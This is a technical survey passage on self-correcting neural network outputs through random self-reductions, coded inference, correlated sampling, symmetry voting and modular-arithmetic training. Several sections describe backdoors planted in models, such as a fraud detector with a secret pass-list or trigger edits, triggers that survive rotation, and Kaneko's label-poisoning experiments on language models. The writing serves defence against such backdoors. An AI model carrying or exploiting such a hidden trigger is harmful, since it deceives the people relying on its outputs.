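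Methods that rely on smoothness need points that are close together, but a polynomial's values can be recovered exactly from distant points using algebra. A polynomial curve through K inputs has degree K − 1, so if f is a polynomial of degree d, the servers' answers lie on a polynomial of degree d(K − 1), and any d(K − 1) + 1 of them determine it. Lipton's corrector is the case K = 2, where the curve is a line through x and one random point, so its queries can be far from x. Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali compared the exact method with splines for a polynomial of degree 3 and five inputs, which requires 13 answers. With 13 or more, the exact method had no error and the splines had an error of about 0.001. With fewer, the exact method's error rose sharply, while the splines remained accurate.

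In experiments with three networks, *Coded Computing for Resilient Distributed Computing* found that splines gave root mean squared errors 9% to 17% lower than Berrut's formula, and classification accuracy relative to the original network 2% to 5% higher. It also found high-frequency noise in the images that Berrut's formula produced, as one would expect from adding faint positive and negative copies of unrelated pictures.

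### Keeping coded queries near the data

The encoder fits its curve to the images in the order they arrive, so the curve may cross large gaps between them. In *Manifold-Aware General Coded Computing for Straggler-Resilient Distributed Computing*, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (September 2026) proposed sorting the images first. They argue that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Coded inputs far from this manifold may act as out-of-distribution inputs, for which the network's outputs are less informative to the decoder.

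Their algorithm computes the distance between every pair of images in the batch and looks for a short path that visits each image once. Finding the shortest path is a version of the traveling salesman problem and takes too long for large batches, so the algorithm starts with some path and repeatedly replaces two links with two others whenever that shortens the path. The encoder then fits its spline to the images in the new order, and everything else stays the same.

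Suppose a batch contains two 3s and two 8s. Images of the same digit are 4 units apart, and images of different digits are 10 units apart. A path that visits the images in the order 3, 8, 3, 8 is 30 units long and crosses between digits three times. In the order 3, 3, 8, 8, it is 18 units long and crosses once. A blend halfway between the two 3s is 2 units from each image and probably still looks like a 3, while a blend halfway between a 3 and an 8 is 5 units from each.

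Moradi and Maddah-Ali tested this on LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with 60 images and 100 servers. Sorting consistently lowered the mean squared error and raised accuracy relative to the original network, and it helped most when many servers were late. In a smaller test with 10 images and 20 servers, where the shortest path is easy to find, the approximate path did almost as well as the shortest one.

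These results fit the idea that networks give less useful answers far from the manifold, but they don't establish it. Sorting also makes the encoder's curve smoother, which lowers the error bound for any smooth function. In the same paper, sorting kept the error close to zero for a polynomial of degree 8 with 12 inputs and 31 servers, while the error of the unsorted scheme grew with the number of late servers. A polynomial has no training data, so no input is off-distribution for it. A similar gain for LeNet5 could come entirely from the smoother curve. Comparing curves that are equally smooth but pass at different distances from real images could separate the two explanations.

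### Training on blends

A network can learn to behave more regularly between images. *Mixup* is a training method that blends two training images as λx + (1 − λ)y, with λ between 0 and 1, and blends their labels in the same proportion. It thus teaches the network the identity that coded inference needs:

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≈ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a network's output on a blend of two images is from the same blend of its outputs on the separate images. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the blended outputs to the output on the blended image. Suppose the network is certain that one image is a cat and the other is a dog. If it classifies their equal blend as 60% cat and 40% dog, the divergence is 0.02. If it classifies the blend as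 99% cat and 1% dog, the divergence is 1.6.

They then trained a student network on blends, using both the blended labels and the outputs of a teacher that had never trained on blends. The teacher's outputs on blends reflected its lack of training on them more than any real similarity between classes. The student nevertheless became more linear between images than its teacher. On CIFAR and ImageNet, it was also more accurate than a baseline network and about ten times less overconfident.

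*Position* (2026) proposes a related check on mixup, which tests whether the logits (the class scores before softmax) change roughly linearly with λ. If a network fit mixup's labels perfectly, its logits would do so only in the middle of the range. For two classes, they would differ by ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is 0 at λ = 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99.

Mixup should therefore help with ApproxIFER's equal blend. It is less certain to help with the two outer queries, because their weights of 1.21 and −0.21 lie outside the range used in training. No amount of training can make the identity exact for every pair of inputs. A function that satisfied it everywhere would be linear apart from a constant, and the example with pairs of bits shows that such a function can't even compute whether two bits differ.

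### From real images to random ones

Coded inference shows that networks often respond to blends of real images regularly enough for a decoder to use their outputs. To test whether this could help a self-corrector, suppose we replaced X₂ in ParM with uniform noise r and trained a parity model on X₁ + r modulo 256. The label would still be f(X₁) + f(r), where f(r) is the deployed network's output on r. But the sum X₁ + r modulo 256 has the same distribution for every X₁, so the parity model, like the denoiser discussed earlier, can only average over all the images that X₁ might have been.

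The parity model works on real images because both images can be recognized from their sum. A random self-reduction rules this out. ParM's results suggest that even partly hiding an image lowers accuracy substantially. Each additional image in the sum makes X₁ harder to make out, and on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of reconstructed answers falls from 87% with one other image to roughly 50% with three.

We could instead pair X₁ with a hundred different real images and take a majority vote. The deployed network would never run on X₁ itself, so its mistake there would not matter directly. But if X₁ is an unusual cat that looks like a dog, it may look like a dog in all hundred sums, and then the parity model makes the same mistake each time.

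## Reductions whose queries follow the training distribution

Networks can be inaccurate on noise and sums of images because they don't normally train on such inputs. A reduction would avoid this problem if each of its queries, taken alone, followed the distribution of natural inputs. The density ratio would then be 1 everywhere, and the network's test accuracy would apply to the queries unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed such reductions for linear functions and polynomials of real numbers.

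They wanted to repair models that someone may have sabotaged. In their tax example, an outside company builds the fraud detector and hides a *backdoor* in it, which lets the company control the output on inputs it chooses. The company could keep a secret list of people whose filings always pass, or sell tax evaders a small edit, such as a different abbreviation in their street address, that makes the detector approve a fraudulent filing. The detector would still be 90% accurate on random filings. In 2022, two of them had shown with other colleagues that some backdoors can't be detected without breaking standard encryption.

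A self-corrector can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues require the corrected answers to be essentially the same whichever model the company supplies, as long as the model's error density is low. The buyer can check that the error density is low by testing the model on a modest number of random labeled inputs.

### Why the usual shift fails

Suppose the natural inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex set in n-dimensional space, such as the unit ball (all points within distance 1 of the origin). The linear corrector would draw a uniform point u from the ball, run the network on u and x − u, and add the answers. The test accuracy applies to u, but the distribution of x − u depends on x. An attacker who wants a wrong answer at x can therefore plant errors where x − u is likely to fall.

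Most of these points are not natural inputs. If n is 100 and x lies halfway between the center and the surface, x − u falls outside the ball about 99% of the time.

### Two points on a line through x

*Correlated sampling* means drawing several points that jointly depend on x, while each alone follows the natural distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues first draw u uniformly from the convex set, then extend the line from x through u to the boundary and pick a second point v on this segment. Since x, u and v lie on one line, a linear function's values at u and v determine its value at x.

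The difficulty is choosing v so that it is also uniform over the whole set. Picking v uniformly along the segment doesn't work, because if x is the center of the ball, v lies within distance 0.5 of the center half the time. The ball of radius 0.5 holds only (1/2)ⁿ of the volume, which is less than 1 part in 10³⁰ for n = 100.

The volume calculation also gives the correct rule for choosing v. The points that lie at most a fraction a of the way from x to the boundary form a shrunken copy of the set, with a share aⁿ of its volume. The distance from x to v should therefore be at most a fraction a of the segment's length with probability aⁿ. The corrector can do this by drawing a number w uniformly between 0 and 1 and going a fraction w^(1/n) of the way to the boundary. Once the direction is fixed, the distance from x to u already has this distribution, so v is a fresh draw of the distance in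 the same direction and therefore has the same distribution as u.

Let r and s be the distances from x to u and v. A linear function, possibly with a constant added, changes at a steady rate along the segment, so

f(x) = (s f(u) − r f(v)) / (s − r).

This formula is exact, but it magnifies errors when u and v are close together, as they usually are in high dimensions. With n = 100 and x at the center, the probability that a point lies within distance r is r¹⁰⁰. More than 99% of points are farther out than 0.95, and two draws differ by about 0.01 on average. For distances of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula becomes

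f(x) = 99f(u) − 98f(v).

Suppose f equals 3 at the center and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance along this line. Given the correct values, 3.49 at u and 3.495 at v, the formula returns 3. If the network's answer is 0.001 too high at u and 0.001 too low at v, the formula returns 3.197, so the error grows by a factor of 197, or about 2n.

This factor does not depend on the position of x, because both distances are proportional to the length of the segment, which cancels out of the formula. At the center of a ball there is a more efficient method, because −u is also uniform and the average of f(u) and f(−u) is f(0). That method requires the ball to be symmetric about x, whereas correlated sampling works for any x in any bounded convex set.

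Although amplification is a drawback, the corrector protects against an attack that can defeat randomized smoothing, in which the attacker corrupts every answer near x. In 100 dimensions, the points within 0.5 of x make up so little of the ball's volume that corrupting all of them has no visible effect on test accuracy. If the smoothing noise is mild, every smoothing query lands among these points, while each query from correlated sampling lands there with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

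### The guarantee for linear functions

Goldwasser and colleagues take the median of the trial results rather than a majority vote, because the answers are real-valued and two trials rarely give exactly the same number. The median lies in any interval that contains more than half of the results, so a minority of wildly wrong results can't move it far.

They prove the following for inputs distributed uniformly over a convex subset of the unit ball. Suppose the true labels are within δ/(20n) of some linear function plus a constant, and the network's answers are within δ/(20n) of the labels, each with exceptions on at most 1% of inputs. Then for every x, the median is within δ of that function's value at x with probability at least 1 − 4e⁻ˢ, where 320s is the number of trials.

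For n = 100 and a desired accuracy of 0.1, the network must be accurate to within 0.00005 on 99% of inputs. With s = 10, the corrector makes 6,400 queries and fails with probability below 1 in 5,000. The number of queries doesn't depend on n. The corrector also needs no labeled examples, whereas fitting a new linear model requires at least on the order of n.

The limit of 1% is stricter than the linear corrector's 25% because the new corrector discards trials in which u and v are too close together. An attacker might arrange for the network's errors to fall mostly in the trials that remain. The proof assumes only that at least an eighth of the trials remain, so a 4% chance of a bad value could become 32%, which is still less than half. (With n = 100, the corrector actually keeps about 78% of trials.)

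An attacker can still shift the answer within the margin of δ by making the network's error depend on the distance from x, as in the example above. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second corrector that prevents any systematic shift. It assumes that the labels are a linear function plus independent noise symmetric around zero. It compares the network with labeled examples to estimate how far the network's errors shift a trial, and subtracts an independent estimate of this shift from each trial, which makes the results symmetric around the right answer.

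The second corrector combines the results by dividing them into batches and averaging the batch medians. The more common method, taking the median of the batch averages, would fail here because a single wild result can ruin a batch's average. If a third of the results are wild, 5 out of 9 batches of two contain at least one.

With about √n × ln n labeled examples, this corrector reduces the error factor from order n to order n^(9/10). The proof guarantees this improvement only for extremely large n. It bounds the failure probability for s examples by 4 exp(−(ln s)²/1152), which stays above 1 until s reaches about 2 × 10¹⁷.

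### Polynomials

For a polynomial of degree d, the corrector draws d + 1 points on the segment, each individually uniform over the set, and interpolates the answers to find the value at distance zero, as Lipton's corrector does. Lipton's corrector works over finite fields, where arithmetic is exact and each answer is either right or wrong, so small errors do not arise.

With real numbers, the error grows by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ. The proof divides the possible distances into 20d² intervals of equal probability. With probability at least 5/6, no two of the d + 1 points fall into the same interval or neighboring ones, so any two distances differ by at least 1/(40nd²) of the segment's length. The interpolation formula divides by d such differences, which gives a factor of at most (80nd²)ᵈ. Other steps in the proof contribute another factor of 4.

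The table gives the guaranteed factors for n = 100. The last column gives the number of coefficients in a general polynomial of that degree, which is also the minimum number of exactly labeled examples needed to determine it.

| Degree | Queries per trial | Largest error density allowed | Error factor in the guarantee | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 2,000 | 101 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5% | 4 × 10⁹ | 5,151 |
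| 3 | 4 | 1.7% | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 176,851 |

These factors cover unfavorable draws, and typical factors are much smaller. Three points at distances 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 multiply the error in a quadratic function by at most about 19,000. But for the guarantee to ensure an answer within 0.1, a network would have to compute the quadratic to within about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks is accurate only to about 1 part in 10⁷.

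Some loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the polynomial that is zero everywhere with 1 − ‖x‖², which has degree 2. Their values at the center of the unit ball are 0 and 1, but almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, where both are close to zero. In 100 dimensions, they differ by less than 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball. A network that always returns 0 is therefore accurate to within 0.1 on nearly all inputs for either polynomial, so nobody can tell from its answers whether the value at the center should be 0 or 1.

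Raising 1 − ‖x‖² to the power d/2 gives the same problem for any even degree d, with a factor of at least n^(d/4). This lower bound is 10 for quadratics in 100 dimensions, far below the guarantee's 4 billion, so a better corrector may exist. Goldwasser and colleagues note that access to random labeled examples would not remove the factor's growth.

The example also shows that x can be an unusual input even when every query follows the training distribution. The center of the ball is such an input, and the network's behavior there barely affects test accuracy. The corrector has to extrapolate f(x) from ordinary points near the surface.

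### Boolean functions

When the inputs are strings of bits, with values 1 and −1, Goldwasser and colleagues use a different method that replaces the whole network. Every function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, known as its Fourier expansion. For instance, the majority of three bits is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

A function is *Fourier-heavy* with threshold τ if every weight in this sum is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority function has four weights of size 0.5, so its threshold is 0.5 even if the input contains a thousand other bits that it ignores.

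A few wrong answers can change each weight only slightly. Suppose the natural inputs are uniform, and the network's mean squared error and the labels' mean squared deviation from the heavy function are each at most (τ/6)². Then each of the network's weights differs from the heavy function's by at most τ/3. For the majority function, this means the network's values for the four true weights are at least 0.33, and all its other weights are at most 0.17.

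The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists all large weights by querying the network. The number of queries grows polynomially with n, although there are 2ⁿ products to consider. The defender then discards the network and estimates the listed weights from random labeled examples. The final model depends on the network only through the list. With overwhelming probability, this list is the same for every sufficiently accurate network, so a backdoor in the network does not carry over to the final model.

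Functions that depend on only log₂ n of the n bits are heavy, and so are decision trees of depth at most log₂ n. The known method for learning them from random examples takes time of order n^(log n), while the defender needs only polynomial time. However, the supplied network must be extremely accurate. For n = 128, the threshold is 1/64, and the network must be wrong on fewer than 2 inputs in a million.

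### Why the distribution must be known

All these methods assume that the natural inputs follow a known uniform distribution and that the labels are close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no corrector that works for every distribution can use fewer resources than training a new model.

Feldman considered a learner that receives random labeled examples and can also query the label of any input. If it succeeds under every distribution, a second learner can imitate it using random examples alone. The second learner draws a large sample and runs the first learner with that sample as the entire population. It answers queries about points in the sample with their known labels and all other queries with arbitrary labels. The arbitrary labels do no harm because the first learner must succeed whatever the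 labels are at points outside the population. The result is accurate on the sample, and a large enough sample represents the true distribution well.

A perfectly honest model can label any input. If a corrector could use it to produce an accurate model under every distribution, the second learner could imitate the corrector without the model, so the corrector would save at most constant factors.

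This argument doesn't apply when the corrector only has to work for uniform inputs, because the imitation runs the corrector on a finite sample, which is far from uniform. Queries can help a great deal in that case. For example, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm uses them to easily learn the noisy parity functions mentioned earlier.

Knowing the distribution isn't enough if f has no structure. Suppose an independent coin toss decides the label of each n-bit string. One string's label then carries no information about any other's, so a corrector can do no better than memorize the answers it receives, and a learner can collect just as many answers from random examples.

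Correlated sampling could work for other known distributions too, since it only needs a fresh draw of the distance in a given direction. But it would not help with photographs, because the line from one photograph through another passes mainly through blends of the two, which are not natural photographs. A fresh draw would therefore land very close to u, and the formula would divide by a difference close to zero. The labels of photographs also don't follow a low-degree polynomial in the pixel values.

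### Correction without a known distribution

The self-corrector in *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, by Arora and colleagues, needs no information about the natural distribution. It is part of a test of whether a function is close to a polynomial of degree d. The test uses Gaussian samples to build a corrected version of the function. If the corrected version passes some checks, it must be a polynomial, and the test then compares it with the original function on natural inputs. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) reduced the number of queries from order d⁵ + (d²/ε) log(1/ε) to order d⁵ + d²/ε, where ε is the share of natural inputs on which the function may deviate. The new dependence on ε is optimal for any fixed degree.

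The Gaussian queries don't depend on the distribution of natural inputs, so they can be far off-distribution for a network. When only approximate agreement is required, Arora and colleagues therefore guarantee acceptance only if the function is close to a polynomial at every point in space, and rejection only if it is far from every such polynomial on natural inputs. A network that is accurate on natural inputs but unreliable elsewhere meets neither condition, so the test may accept or reject it.

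As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, closeness at every point rules out backdoors by assumption, and nobody can check it efficiently. Their condition concerns average accuracy, which a few random examples can confirm. The error also grows much faster in Arora and colleagues' method, by a factor of 2^(n^O(d)) instead of n^O(d). If the hidden constants were 1, the factor for quadratics in 100 dimensions would be 2^10,000 instead of 10,000. Neither result is strictly stronger, because correlated sampling requires a known distribution.

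### Symmetries

We can also keep queries natural by using a symmetry of f. For example, whether a road map contains a loop doesn't depend on how we number the towns. If f is a graph property like this one, we can renumber the vertices at random several times, run the neural network on each renumbered graph, and take a vote. If every numbering is equally likely in the natural distribution, renumbering a random natural graph gives another graph from the same distribution. We don't need to know anything else about that distribution, and f can be as complicated as we like.

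Rotating images works in the same way if the images have no preferred orientation, as with cells on a microscope slide. It fails for ordinary photographs, because they rarely show objects upside down. Rotating handwritten digits can even change the correct answer, since a 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Rotating by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees also blurs the image slightly.

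However, each query is a transformed copy of x, so its distribution depends on x, and these reductions aren't random self-reductions in the sense defined earlier. For example, consider the 64 graphs on four labeled vertices, where each of the six possible edges is present with probability one half. Relabeling the vertices of a path through all four gives one of 12 graphs, while relabeling a square gives one of only 3.

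Suppose a network gets 3 of the 12 paths wrong and everything else right. Its error density is 3/64, or about 5%. For any path, a random renumbering produces a wrong answer a quarter of the time, and a majority vote corrects it. Suppose instead that the network gets only the 3 squares wrong. The error density is the same, but a renumbered square is still a square, so the vote is always wrong for squares.

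The vote can even increase the number of errors. If the network errs on 7 of the 12 paths, the vote is wrong on all 12. In general, if the distribution of natural inputs has the symmetry and the network has error density ε, at most a fraction 2ε of natural inputs can have errors on half or more of their copies. Voting therefore guarantees an error density of at most 2ε, compared with ε for the network alone. In practice, voting may well help when errors depend on accidental features such as the numbering. It has no effect if the network already gives the same answer for every numbering, as many networks for graphs do by design.

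An attacker can exploit this weakness by choosing a trigger that the symmetry preserves. If a small red square anywhere in an image activates a backdoor, rotating the image doesn't remove the trigger. The softmax identity that Erata and colleagues found has the same weakness.

No choice of symmetry avoids the problem as long as f takes the same value on every copy of x, because f would have to be constant if the copies included every possible input. A full random self-reduction needs transformations that change the answer in a known way. In the earlier example with sums modulo 10, the random elements changed the sum from 2 to 9, and the corrector could undo the change because it had chosen those elements.

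### Later work and trained networks

Goldwasser and colleagues ran no experiments, and there appears to be no published test of correlated sampling on a trained neural network. So far, researchers have taken up the work mainly in theory and in discussions of backdoor defenses.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, cite it as a way to remove even undetectable backdoors by using the structure of the true labels. They study a different setting, in which the defender trains the model honestly and an attacker then chooses difficult inputs. For one artificial task, and under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. Like a self-corrector, their defender computes after x arrives, but it doesn't query the trained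 model then. They leave open whether some tasks require reusing the trained model to answer robustly.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. The training procedure must learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labeled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. Kaneko describes the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues as the natural response when the defender can't obtain such examples.

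Kaneko's experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, a sequence of 16 numbers was a trigger if the number at a secret position was large enough. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule instead depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the backdoored models and the defender's models did no better than chance. The experiments tested whether a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule, but did not test self-correction.

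A first experiment on correlated sampling could train a network on a linear function with inputs from a 100-dimensional ball. The factor of about 200 may be too pessimistic for such a network, because it assumes that the errors at u and v have opposite signs. But u and v are typically only about 0.01 apart, so a smooth network probably makes nearly the same error at both. If a ReLU network is exactly linear between them, the formula extends that linear piece back to x, and the result depends mostly on the network's slope along the line. If the slope is off by 0.05 per unit and x is at the center, the corrected answer is off by about 0.05, plus or minus the network's error at u.

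## Tasks in which networks train on uniformly random inputs

Correlated sampling changes the reduction so that its queries match the training data. We can instead keep the reduction and train the network on inputs distributed like the queries. For the linear and polynomial correctors, these inputs are drawn uniformly from a finite group or from vectors over a finite field. If we can get correct answers for these inputs and the network learns the function from them, its test accuracy again applies to the queries.

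Correct answers for random inputs are easy to compute in modular arithmetic, but they are unavailable for images and impractical to compute for large permanents. Researchers have trained many small networks on modular arithmetic, mostly to study how networks learn, so we know fairly well when the learning succeeds.

### Multiplication modulo 113

Let f(x, y) = xy modulo 113. To find f(x, y), the corrector draws r and s independently and uniformly from 0 to 112 and uses the identity

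xy = f(x + r, y + s) − f(x + r, s) − f(r, y + s) + f(r, s).

If we multiply out the right-hand side, every term containing r or s cancels. This is Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's four-product corrector with the random parts written as shifts. The corrector only adds and subtracts, so the network does all the multiplication.

Each query pairs either x + r or r with either y + s or s. All four numbers are uniform, and r is independent of s, so each query is equally likely to be any of the 113² = 12,769 pairs.

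Suppose x = 20, y = 30, r = 100 and s = 50. The queries are (7, 80), (7, 50), (100, 80) and (100, 50), and a correct network outputs 108, 11, 90 and 28. Then 108 − 11 − 90 + 28 = 35, which is 20 × 30 modulo 113.

If the network errs on 2% of all pairs, a trial fails with probability at most 8%, wherever the errors lie. A majority vote over 11 trials, which takes 44 runs of the network, then fails at most about 9 times in 100,000. The vote works for any error rate below 12.5%.

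### Small networks that learn the whole table

With so few pairs, an experimenter can train a network on some and test it on all the others. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) did this for a range of operations modulo 97, giving the network each number as an abstract symbol. In a typical run on division, the network learned its training pairs in under 1,000 steps but showed almost no sign of generalizing for the next 100,000. It took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect on the unseen pairs. *Grokking* now refers to this kind of delayed generalization.

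The delay matters to a corrector. A network that has memorized 30% of the pairs and guesses on the rest has perfect training accuracy, but its error density of about 69% makes it useless to the corrector. With enough further training, the same network may become almost free of errors.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of the additions modulo 113. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reports 100% accuracy for multiplication modulo 113, also with 30% of the pairs. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on 20% of the multiplications modulo 97. All five of their transformers and all five of their simpler fully connected networks reached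 99% accuracy on the rest.

Nguyen also worked out how the network multiplies. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its *discrete logarithm*. To multiply 9 by 27, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and compute 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. The network represents each number by a few waves in its discrete logarithm and uses trigonometric identities to add the logarithms as angles. Nanda and colleagues had found the same mechanism for addition, without the logarithms. Power and colleagues' analysis would suggest this similarity, because for a network that receives abstract symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed.

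Zero has no discrete logarithm, and Nguyen left it out of the data, as did Manir and Rupa. About 1.8% of the corrector's queries contain a zero. If the network got all of these wrong and everything else right, a trial would fail at most about 7% of the time. The corrector can avoid these failures by answering such queries itself, since the product is always 0.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) tested a transformer design meant to speed up grokking. The networks again trained on 30% of the pairs, but pairs containing zero were included. In all ten runs on multiplication modulo 113, accuracy on unseen pairs passed 95%. Queries can also be training pairs, so a network that is right on all of those and on 95% of the others has an error density of 3.5%, and a trial fails at most 14% of the time.

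However, the same design passed 95% in only one of ten runs for subtraction modulo 113, and in none for addition modulo 59. In another test by Hampton and colleagues, all 25 two-layer networks of a standard design passed 95%, but 22 later fell to 95% or below at least once, and two ended training at or below that level. A developer therefore needs to measure the error density of the final network, since an earlier version may have been better or worse.

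Other experiments also had mixed results. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports over 99% accuracy on addition for six moduli from 73 to 149, but not for 61, perhaps because the 30% of the table used for training was only about 1,100 pairs. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks trained on half of all pairs modulo 97 generalized for four operations but never exceeded 78% accuracy on unseen pairs for two others.

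Power and colleagues found one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, that their networks only memorized and couldn't learn, even from 95% of the pairs. Lipton's corrector can still recover the missing pairs. It needs four queries per trial because the polynomial has degree 3. A network that has memorized 95% of the pairs is wrong on at most 5% of all pairs, so a trial fails at most 20% of the time, and a majority vote over repeated trials gives the correct value. A lookup table of the training data would work just as well as the network.

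### Long sums

A sum of 16 numbers modulo 257 has about 4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so no network can train on a sizable share of them. The sum is a linear function, and the two-query corrector works if the network is right on more than 75% of uniform inputs. But this function is very hard for networks to learn from uniform inputs.

In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to add 16 numbers under a modulus, using millions of uniformly random examples. On new examples, only 1.2% of its answers were off by no more than 0.5% of the modulus, about what guessing would achieve. One difficulty is that the sum wraps round the modulus about eight times on average. Changing any one of the 16 numbers can also change the answer completely, so small adjustments to the network give little indication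 of how to improve it.

Networks therefore learn poorly from the distribution that the corrector needs. Saxena and colleagues trained on skewed inputs instead. For each example, they chose how many positions to fill with random numbers and set the rest to zero, which produced many short, easy sums alongside the long ones. On uniform test inputs, 99.8% of the answers now had an error within 0.5% of the modulus. For sums of 128 numbers modulo 974,269, the figure was 93.3%.

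These answers are close, but a corrector needs exact answers to produce an exact result. When the modulus is 974,269, each answer can be off by about 4,900, so the difference between two answers can be off by about 9,700. That may be accurate enough for some purposes, but it doesn't determine the exact sum.

In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) train networks on uniform inputs by changing the labels. In a fixed share of cases, the network must give the sum modulo a multiple of the original modulus, such as five times 257, so that the sum wraps 1.6 times instead of eight. At test time, they use only the answer for the original modulus and measure how often it is exactly right on uniform inputs.

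The table compares training on uniformly random inputs with training on the skewed inputs of Saxena and colleagues. Each network trained on a million examples. The last column gives the two-query union bound for the networks trained on uniform inputs.

| Numbers added | Modulus | Exact answers, skewed training | Exact answers, uniform training | Trial fails at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 92.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
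| 16 | 257 | 63.8% | 99.4% | 1.2% |
| 32 | 257 | 44.9% | 88.5% | 23% |
| 64 | 257 | 23.4% | 81.1% | 38% |
| 64 | 433 | 11.4% | 53.8% | no guarantee |

Networks trained on uniform inputs meet the corrector's 75% requirement in four of these cases, and networks trained on skewed inputs meet it in one. Saxena and colleagues used ten times as many distinct examples in their own experiments, so their networks may have given more exact answers than the table suggests.

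Kikuchi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difference between training and test inputs. The domination bound limits how large that part can be. They describe a skewed training distribution in which about 15% of the examples are uniform inputs, with all 16 positions filled at random. The density ratio is therefore at most 6.7, and the error on uniform inputs is at most 6.7 times the error on skewed ones. A network that errs on 36% of uniform inputs must err on at least 5% of skewed inputs, so it hadn't fully learned those either.

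Saxena and colleagues' method also helped with scalar products, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. The four-query identity for xy also applies to scalar products. Modulo 97, accuracy was 100% with two or four terms but 78% with eight, below the 87.5% needed for a four-query self-reduction. Training on uniform inputs gave about 2% accuracy.

### Parities

The parity of a string of bits is its sum modulo 2, so the two-query corrector applies here too. When Saxena and colleagues trained a transformer only on 256-bit strings, it was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. When they varied the length of the training strings, it was right on 99.4% of full-length strings. At that accuracy, a trial of the corrector fails at most 1.2% of the time.

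*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) studies the parity of a small subset of the input bits. Each bit is 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in the subset, which has an odd number of them. Half of the training inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the bits in the subset are either all 1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random.

Under the uniform distribution, no single bit gives information about the label. In the skewed half, every bit in the subset equals the label, so the first training step picks out these bits. Daniely and Malach proved that a large enough two-layer network then reaches a small error on the mixture. Because half of the mixture is uniform, the error on uniform inputs is at most twice the error on the mixture, so an error of less than 12.5% on the mixture is enough for the corrector.

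If the theorem's hidden constants were 1, getting its bound below 12.5% would take over two billion neurons, even for a parity of three bits. Preparing the skewed half also requires knowing which bits matter, and anyone who knows that can compute the parity directly. In the paper's only experiment, a network had to decide whether the sum of three handwritten digits was odd or even. It was right almost 80% of the time, while linear models barely beat chance. Daniely and Malach did not measure accuracy on uniform bits.

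### Learning a secret from random examples

Saxena and colleagues became interested in modular sums through cryptography. In the *learning with errors* problem, an attacker receives a uniformly random matrix A and the vector b = As + e modulo q, where e is a small random error, and tries to find the secret vector s. Several new encryption standards rely on this problem being hard. In a series of attacks called SALSA, researchers train a transformer to predict the entries of b from the rows of A, then extract s from its predictions.

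According to Saxena and colleagues, even low accuracy can be enough to recover the secret. They measured success by the number of secrets recovered rather than by accuracy on uniform inputs. They left out the error e and used 64-entry secrets with six 1s and the rest 0s. Their attack found the secret in 15% to 20% of attempts, depending on the modulus. Earlier attacks worked only when the secret required adding about three numbers. Ordinary linear algebra easily solves the problem when there is no error, so the experiment tests the network's ability to learn and doesn't threaten the encryption.

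A smaller version of the task is to learn a function f(x) = sx modulo p, such as 7x modulo 101, where the number s is secret. *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024) reports that transformers failed to reach perfect accuracy on held-out inputs and interprets this as a sign that the task is difficult. However, a corrector would need only 75% accuracy.

### Arithmetic in language models

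For language models, arithmetic has the necessary algebra, and a computer can label any random problem, but numbers in ordinary text are far from uniform. Small numbers, round numbers and recent years are common, while a number like 7,318 is rare. To correct a model's answer to 24 × 60 modulo 10,007, the four-query corrector would query the model on products such as 7,318 × 4,462.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues measured the effect of number frequency on the accuracy of models with up to 6 billion parameters. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth.

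Correction can do harm when a model is much less accurate on random inputs than on common ones. Suppose a model is right on 95% of products of common numbers but only 40% of products of random ones. If its errors are independent, it answers all four queries correctly less than 3% of the time, so the corrector would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

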